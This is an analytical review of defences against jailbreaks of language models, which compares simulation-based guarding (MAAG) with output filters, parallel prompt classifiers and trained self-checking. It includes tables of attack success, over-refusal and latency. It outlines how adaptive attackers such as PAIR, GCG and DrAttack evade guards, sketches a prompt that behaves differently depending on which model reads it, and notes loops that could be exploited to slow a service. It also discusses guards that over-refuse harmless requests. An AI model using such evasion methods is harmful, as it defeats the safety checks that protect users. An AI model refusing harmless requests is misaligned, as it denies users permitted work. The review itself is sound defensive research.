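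Mistakes in the other direction make a guard refuse more harmless requests. Choi and colleagues found that earlier guards with adaptive memories refused 28% to 53% of harmless requests to agents, while their own refused 7% to 14%. They attribute the difference to storing conditions for allowing requests as well as for blocking them. They also report that attempts to poison the memory changed the success rate of attacks on their guard by less than one percentage point. MAAG has no comparable test.

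Even a correct rule can cause over-refusal if the guard applies it to the wrong prompts. The rule-memory system in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework* refused 3.6% of XSTest's safe questions with an empty memory and 9.6% after learning from all four attack families. The paper nevertheless claims that over-refusal doesn't increase as the memory grows, and attributes the refusals to the component that classifies prompts, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But such mistakes cause few refusals when there are no rules to apply, and they caused more as the memory grew.

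One precaution is not to assume a request was safe just because it raised no alarm. *AgentAntibody* (2026) applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The system allows an action that matches nothing in its memory, but doesn't record it as a harmless example. If a user later reports a successful attack or a false alarm, the system corrects the entry responsible. MAAG could similarly add to its harmless collection only when a person has confirmed the label. But it would learn more slowly, and users who wanted harmful answers would have no reason to report them.

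### Testing against an attacker who adapts

DoubtProbe, the defence by Yin and colleagues, tries to detect disguised requests by checking what they lose when a model simplifies them. One model turns the prompt into a structured summary, another rebuilds the prompt from the summary alone, and a third compares the result with the original. An ordinary request should survive largely intact, but a request hidden in computer code may lose important parts, which DoubtProbe treats as a sign of deception. A separate model audits the original prompt for harmful intent, and the system blocks the prompt if it fails either check.

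Yin and colleagues first tested the defence against unseen attacks on fixed sets of prompts, with Qwen2.5 72B as the target. The first four rows of the table give the attack success rates. DAN prompts tell a model to play a character that can "do anything now".

| Test set | No defence | Comparison only | Audit only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
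| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of nine attack sets | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

These checks, unlike MAAG's two stages, worked better together than alone, perhaps because neither could cancel the other's alarm. The comparison caught requests rearranged as code, and the audit caught fluent requests whose meaning was still clear. DAN prompts remained a problem because they keep the request intact and change the role the model is supposed to play.

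They then tested the defence against three attacks that could adjust their prompts using feedback from the defended system, with 100 harmful goals for each. LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreaks, succeeded on 4% of the goals. PAIR succeeded on 10% and a version of AutoDAN on 22%. An operator who relied on the 3.3% average from the fixed sets would therefore have been too confident in the defence.

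The difference is less certain for PAIR, which appears in both kinds of test. Its fixed prompts succeeded 4 times out of 82 and its adaptive attack 10 times out of 100, a gap that could easily be chance. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the adaptive attacks would have succeeded without DoubtProbe, so we can't calculate how much protection it gave. Their PAIR attacker was Vicuna 13B, an old and fairly weak model, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

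Other adaptive evaluations from 2025 and 2026 generally found the same pattern, often with a much larger gap. Defences that stopped nearly every prompt in a fixed set failed far more often when attackers could search for prompts that would get past them. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework* claims that its rule memory resists an adaptive attack that combines several formats, but it gives no success rate for that attack.

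Leng and colleagues report no adaptive attack on MAAG, but their results show what an attacker could gain from the simplest adaptation, choosing the method that MAAG catches least often. Averaged over the five target models, MAAG missed 17% of the attacks in the main test, but an attacker who used the best of the six methods against each model would have got past it 56% of the time. Not all of the prompts that got past MAAG would have drawn a harmful answer from the target model, though.

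A more determined attacker would look for prompts that affect the simulator and the target model differently. For example, a prompt could ask for a soup recipe if the model reading it was made by OpenAI, and for something harmful otherwise. GPT-4o mini might draft the recipe while Llama 3 followed the harmful instruction. The reviewer also reads the prompt and might notice the trick, but the draft would wrongly suggest that the target model's answer is harmless.

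A practical way to test this would be to run PAIR against the whole pipeline, once with memory updates on and once with them off. Updates might help the defence, since each failed attempt that MAAG stored would make similar prompts easier to recognise, but they might also help the attacker, since MAAG could store each successful attack in its harmless collection.

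## What simulation costs, and when checking the real answer is better

MAAG needs a draft and at least one review before the target model starts its own answer. The sixth premise is that the protection justifies this time and computation, and that an operator couldn't get the same protection with less of either.

Let *f* be the time the first filter takes, *s* the share of prompts that go on to simulation, *r* the average number of rounds of drafting and review, and *d* and *v* the time for one draft and one review. Then

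expected delay = *f* + *s* × *r* × (*d* + *v*).

Suppose the filter takes 0.1 seconds and sends 5% of prompts to simulation. Those prompts need 1.5 rounds on average, and each round takes 2 seconds to draft and 1 second to review. The expected delay is 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.5 × 3, or about 0.33 seconds. If the system simulates every prompt, as the first version of MAAG does, the delay rises to 4.6 seconds.

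The wait averages 0.33 seconds, but most users wait 0.1 seconds and the 5% whose prompts look suspicious wait 4.6 seconds on average. Many of that 5% will be honest people, because attacks are rare even among suspicious prompts.

An attacker can also make the loop run longer. If each draft has the same chance of rejection, an average of 1.5 rounds means the reviewer rejects a third of drafts. A prompt designed to make every draft fail would use all the rounds the system allows. With a limit of five, each such prompt would occupy the two models for 15 seconds, so an attacker could slow the service down with little effort by sending many of them.

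### MAAG's running time

Leng and colleagues compare the running cost of MAAG with that of four other defences, including GradSafe, which detects jailbreaks from a model's gradients.

| Defence | Cost | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| GradSafe | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| Self-Examination | 2.12 | 0.47 |
| MAAG | 2.94 | 0.34 |
| PARDEN | 5.04 | 0.20 |

The table in the paper gives no units. Each throughput is the reciprocal of the cost (1 ÷ 2.94 = 0.34, for example), so the costs are most naturally read as seconds per query and the throughputs as queries per second. But the paper's text gives MAAG's extra delay as about 10 seconds per query, more than three times the figure in the table.

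Both figures could be right if the system processed between three and four queries at once on average. Each query could then take 10 seconds while the system finished one every 2.94 seconds. The paper doesn't mention parallel processing, so this is a guess. A user would still wait 10 seconds for an answer.

It is also unclear whether the figures for Self-Examination and PARDEN include the time the target model takes to write its answer. Both defences read that answer, which the target model would have written anyway. If the 2.12 seconds in the table for Self-Examination include that time, the defence adds a delay of less than 2.12 seconds.

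Leng and colleagues consider MAAG's delay reasonable because the system needs no expensive training, but training is only an occasional expense for the operator, while the delay affects users on every query. At 10 seconds per query, a million queries a day would add up to about 2,800 hours of waiting.

### The first word and the last

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, so users notice both when the first word appears and when the answer is complete. The table compares four arrangements for handling one suspicious but harmless prompt. It uses the times from the first example and assumes that the target model starts at once and takes 10 seconds to write its answer.

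| Arrangement | First word appears after | Answer is complete after |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Simulate, then let the target model answer | 4.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Hold back the real answer, review it, then release it | 11.1 seconds | 11.1 seconds |
| Check the prompt for 0.5 seconds while the target model writes | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds |

Users see the first word sooner with simulation than with a review of the real answer, but the full answer arrives later because two models write answers one after the other. The first word comes sooner only if the draft is short. If the simulator's draft were as long as the real answer, one round of drafting and review would take 11 seconds before the target model could start writing. A short draft is quicker but may leave out the detail that would have made the answer harmful.

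If only 5% of prompts go through either process, the average wait for the first word is 0.33 seconds with simulation and 0.65 seconds with a review of the real answer. Simulation would therefore save about a third of a second on average, but the guard may review a different answer from the one the user receives.

### Holding back the real answer

Reviewing the target model's own answer removes the need for the second premise, because no simulated answer has to stand in for the real one. The reviewer can still make mistakes, but it will no longer miss a harmful answer because the simulated draft was harmless.

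As before, let *p* be the chance of a harmful answer from the target model and *q* the chance of a harmful draft. Now let *m* be the chance that the reviewer misses a harmful text. If these events are independent and the guard releases every prompt whose draft looks harmless, the attack succeeds with probability

*p* × *m* when the guard reviews the real answer, and

*p* × (1 − *q*(1 − *m*)) when it reviews a draft.

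If *p* and *q* are both 60% and *m* is 10%, the attack succeeds 6% of the time when the reviewer checks the real answer and 27.6% of the time when it checks a draft. The gap shrinks if the draft and the real answer tend to agree, and disappears if they always do.

The strongest evidence for this arrangement comes from Anthropic's guards for Claude. In the original system, adding an output filter to a prompt classifier cut the success rate of attacks from about 2% to 0.5%. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people tried to break the defence, while MAAG has had no comparable test.

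Anthropic's output filter can read an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the full answer, but some harmful text may get out before the filter reacts. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* allow for partial answers. An answer counts as a breach if it covers enough topics from a prepared list, and the grader is told to consider whether an incomplete answer still makes significant progress. An operator can reduce the risk by showing the user the text a few sentences behind what the model has written, which adds a short delay.

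*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor system that reduces the compute needed for review. It has two stages, and the first classifier needs less compute than the second. The paper also tests a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity, as a possible first stage. The probe uses the activity in every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. Claude already computes those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work.

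The probe learned from the scores of a larger classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on more than about a quarter of the available examples did not improve it. Alone, the probe was nearly as hard to attack as separate classifiers, including one built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with a separate classifier made the guard harder to attack and reduced the compute it needed.

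Each guard in the comparison was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. On similar traffic, that would be about 1,000 refusals per million requests. Some WildChat requests may deserve refusal, so the guards may refuse less than 0.1% of harmless requests.

A simulator made by another company can't provide evidence from the target model's internal activity as it answers, because that activity doesn't exist until the target model answers.

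### Checking the prompt in parallel

A guard can also work while the target model is writing. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sends each prompt to the target model and to a second model that looks for a harmful request. The system holds back the target model's output until the second model replies "No", meaning it found nothing harmful. If the second model finds a harmful request, the user receives a refusal that names the harmful part.

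The direct version of SelfDefend's guard quotes any part of the prompt that breaks the rules. The intent version first summarises what the user really wants, then judges that summary. Neither version reads the target model's answer, so SelfDefend is a prompt classifier even though it holds that answer back.

If the guard takes *g* seconds and the target model takes *t* seconds to write its whole answer, the extra time before the answer is complete is roughly

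max(0, *g* − *t*).

A harmless prompt usually causes no delay by this measure, because writing "No" takes less time than writing an answer. In three of the four configurations built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no delay.

Wang, Wu and colleagues then trained two small guards, based on Llama 2 7B, to copy GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts. They measured the average delay over ten kinds of attack and one set of ordinary questions.

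| Defence | Average extra delay |
|---|---|
| SelfDefend, direct version | 0.032 seconds |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 0.077 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.285 seconds |
| Llama Guard | 0.510 seconds |
| SmoothLLM, which queries the target model several times | 21.807 seconds |

These delays are based on total times, so they may understate what a user notices when an answer appears word by word. If the target model produces its first word after 0.2 seconds and the guard takes 0.5 seconds, the user waits an extra 0.3 seconds for that word, even if the answer finishes on time. This extra wait is still much shorter than the wait for a simulated answer.

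With GPT-4 in both roles, SelfDefend also lowered the average success rate of fixed attack prompts from 32% to 5%. The trained guards did less well when attackers could adjust their prompts to the whole defended system. The next table gives attack success rates for the direct version protecting GPT-3.5. TAP is related to PAIR and explores several lines of attack in a branching search.

| Attack | No guard | Prompts made against GPT-3.5 alone | Prompts adjusted to the defended system |
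|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 72% | 7% | 22% |
| TAP | 67% | 17% | 20% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 64% | 3% | 17% |

In another test, the attacker had full access to the guard's weights. GCG misled the direct guard on 8% of requests when it attacked the guard alone. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues used GCG to attack the guard and Llama 2 in the same prompt, the attack succeeded on 32%. Each success required misleading the guard too, so the 8% probably understates how vulnerable the guard is. The intent guard let through only 4% in the joint attack.

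Because both guards read only the prompt, heavily disguised requests were still hard to catch. With GPT-3.5 as the target model, DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, got past the direct version of SelfDefend 62% of the time and the intent version 16%. Summarising the user's aim apparently helped to put the parts back together. Both guards were trained only on English prompts. When used without the target model's own safety training, the two guards missed 75% and 58% of harmful requests in Bengali.

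An operator could run a simulator in parallel with the target model too. In the earlier example, 4.5 seconds of drafting and review would fit within the 10 seconds the target model needs. But the target model would already be writing the real answer, and the reviewer could read that instead. The draft would help only if it were finished much sooner than the real answer and the operator wanted to start releasing that answer before it was complete.

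### One model that drafts, checks and answers

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, train the target model to draft and review its own answers. In their method, Answer-Then-Check, the model first writes a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would give, then compares the summary with safety policies, and finally answers or refuses. The user sees only the last step.

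The training set has 80,426 examples, which fall into four groups.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 12,412 | 16,179 |
| Wording of a jailbreak | 22,763 | 29,072 |

The largest group is harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. These should teach the model that a strange story isn't enough reason to refuse. For the harmful requests, Cao and colleagues needed draft answers that most models would refuse to write, so they used Dolphin, an uncensored model. Other models then shortened the drafts, identified the policy each one broke and explained the violation.

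The table gives the percentage of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack. The model trained without a draft learned from 262,000 examples that had no checking step. The last row uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

| Defence | Average, graded by Llama Guard | Average, graded by HarmBench's classifier | PAIR only, graded by Llama Guard |
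|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 65.3 | 26.2 |
| Llama Guard reviews the real answer | 78.1 | 87.1 | 50.8 |
| Training without a draft | 71.7 | 84.9 | 32.9 |
| Answer-Then-Check | 90.5 | 95.8 | 69.7 |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 99.3 | 99.6 | 96.8 |

The second row seems to count against reviewing real answers, but Llama Guard is both the filter in that row and the grader in the first results column. It graded 22% of all responses as harmful, even though it had let each of them through as the filter, so the filter and the grader probably received different inputs or instructions. Perhaps the filter received the answer with the jailbreak prompt, while the grader received it with the original plain request. Cao and colleagues say that such filters remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. If the jailbreak prompt is the cause, a better choice of input could improve the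 filter without any simulation.

In one comparison, Answer-Then-Check was trained only on prompts from the collection behind the "training without a draft" row. It still did better against several attacks, with 63,000 examples instead of 262,000. This suggests that the training format helped, but the format adds a written safety analysis as well as a draft, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the draft alone.

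A closer comparison is with deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. Cao and colleagues made their own version, which gave safe responses to an average of 90.0% of prompts across two attacks, compared with 93.3% for Answer-Then-Check without reinforcement learning. The percentages imply 313 prompts per attack, so the difference is 20 prompts out of 626. On this evidence, drafting an answer may help a model that already reasons about policy, but not by much.

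Reinforcement learning gave the best results, but it rewards the model for writing a safe summary as well as a safe final answer. After this training, the model often writes a harmless summary in response to an attack, so the summary no longer reveals what the attacker wanted. Most of the protection then comes from training, as in an ordinary model that has learned to refuse.

### Training, prompting and the hidden wait

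MAAG's simulator and reviewer rely entirely on instructions and have no special training for their roles. Cao and colleagues conclude that instructions alone are insufficient. Telling GPT-4.1 to put safety before helpfulness raised its share of safe responses to two attacks from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-V3's share rose from 35% to 80%, but the share of XSTest's safe questions that it answered fell from 95% to 81%. Two reasoning models asked to reflect on safety gave safe responses 76% and 80% of the time.

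All of these results are below the 93.3% for Answer-Then-Check. But the models were told to prioritise safety or reflect on it, not to draft an answer and compare it with a policy, so the comparison doesn't settle how well the full procedure would work without training. The models also date from 2025. The necessary training may not need much data, though, because 500 examples gave results comparable to those from the full set.

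Over-refusal did not increase. Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.6% of the safe questions in XSTest before training, 97.2% afterwards and 99.2% with reinforcement learning. The model lost a little general ability, as its average score on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 59.8%, or to 57.6% with reinforcement learning.

Answer-Then-Check also lets a model give a supportive reply when refusing would be wrong, for example to someone who mentions self-harm. Cao and colleagues included 524 training examples of this kind. Two judge models rated the trained Llama model's replies above those from a system with a Llama Guard filter in more than 80% of comparisons. An operator using a separate filter could write a supportive message for such cases, but the message would be harder to adapt to what the person had said.

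The extra steps in Answer-Then-Check took less time than one might expect from using a separate simulator. Qwen 2.5 7B took 77 seconds to work through a set of mathematics problems with Answer-Then-Check and 58 seconds without it. On harmful requests, the trained model took 46 seconds and the original model took 177, because the trained model refused briefly while the original wrote long harmful answers.

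Those are times for whole test sets, so they don't show how long one person waits. The average response to the mathematics problems grew from 550 to 911 tokens. If the visible answers stayed the same length, the model wrote about 360 hidden tokens before the first visible one. At 50 tokens a second, that would take 7 seconds, longer than the 4.6 seconds in the simulation example.

An adaptive variant avoids most of this wait by skipping the draft and the check on ordinary requests. The researchers added 1,000 ordinary instructions with direct answers to the training set. Response length on the mathematics problems then fell to 600 tokens, while safety against attacks stayed about the same. Whether the variant runs the check depends only on the prompt, so an attack that looks ordinary enough could avoid it. IMAG, the revised version of MAAG, has the same weakness.

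Answer-Then-Check reduces the mismatch between draft and answer, because the same model writes both and can see its draft when it answers. The two can still differ, because the model checks a summary of a few sentences and writes the detailed answer afterwards. A summary that mentions "common household chemicals" might pass even though the full answer gives quantities. An output filter could catch this. The method also requires access to the target model's weights, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

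### Reviewing in stages

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, combine a check of the prompt with a review of the real answer. Their system works as follows:

1. The model summarises the user's intent and refuses if it is clearly harmful.
2. Otherwise the model writes its answer, reviews it and gives it a risk score from 0 to 1.
3. The system releases an answer that scores below 0.3 and refuses one that scores above 0.7. If the score is in between, the model rewrites the answer to remove the risky parts.

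Five attacks on an undefended Qwen 2.5 7B had success rates of 34% to 84%. SafeBehavior reduced the rate to zero for four of the attacks and to 5% for the fifth, Papillon, which automatically mutates its prompts and keeps them short and readable. The results on Mistral 7B were similar.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also tested the stages separately. The average attack success rate was 6% with only the prompt check, 3% with only the answer review, and 0.2% with both. This is further evidence that an operator can get most of the benefit of reading an answer without drafting a separate one.

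The third stage may weaken the defence overall. The Papillon attack succeeded 1% of the time against the first two stages together but 5% of the time against the full system. The system doesn't review an answer again after rewriting it, so any harmful content that remains reaches the user. A second review would probably help, but it would add to the delay.

The paper also reports that changing the 0.3 threshold hardly affected attack success. This is partly because the reviewer's instructions allow only five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 therefore produces the same decisions, with 0.5 as the only score that leads to a rewrite.

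SafeBehavior refused none of the 150 borderline but harmless requests that a language model wrote for its test set. With a sample this small, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. Most of the other defences in the comparison also refused 2% or less of them, which suggests the requests were fairly easy to recognise as harmless.

The system was fast when the first stage stopped an attack and slower when a long prompt reached the later stages. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured these times on attacks, but an ordinary request has to pass the first check, wait for the full answer and then wait for the review. The measured times may therefore understate the delay for honest users.

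### When a separate simulation is still useful

Some actions, such as making a payment or deleting a database, can't be undone. A guard can hold such an action for review, as it would an answer, but a simulation may reveal effects that the command doesn't show. The evidence on predictive guards for agents is mixed, so an operator should compare their predictions with real outcomes before relying on them. For the most serious actions, asking a person to approve is safer.

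Simulation can help when the system can't hold back the real answer for review. In a spoken conversation, an 11-second pause would be intolerable, and cutting the model off mid-sentence may be too late. The same problem arises when a company's guard receives the prompts but its supplier sends the answers directly to users. A simulated draft lets the reviewer see something like the whole answer before the real one begins. If the simulator is fast enough, users may accept the shorter wait.

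**When the target model is expensive to run.** Let *c* be the cost of a draft, *C* the cost of the target model's answer and *b* the share of simulated prompts that the guard blocks. Both arrangements need a review, so with a single round, simulation is cheaper than reviewing the real answer when

*c* < *b* × *C*.

If the guard blocks one suspicious prompt in ten, the draft must use less than a tenth of the real answer's compute for simulation to save compute overall. An exact copy of the target model would exceed that limit unless its drafts were much shorter than the real answers. A small simulator could stay within it but is more likely to misunderstand a disguised request. Simulation helps most when the target model would work on a task for an hour, because a brief plan might expose the harm using a tiny fraction of the compute.

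Simulation can help label new attacks offline. When a guard blocks a prompt before the target model answers, there is no real answer to inspect. To find out whether the prompt was an attack, an operator could have several simulators, including an uncensored one, draft answers overnight and ask people to check the doubtful cases. Extra drafts and longer reviews wouldn't delay users, because none are waiting for the result.

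The operator can then use the labels to train a faster guard. Cao and colleagues did something similar when they had an uncensored model draft harmful answers and turned the results into training examples. SelfDefend also trained its small guards on verdicts from larger models, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* did with its probe. The compute-heavy work happens once, during training, and the guard can then handle live traffic without a simulator.
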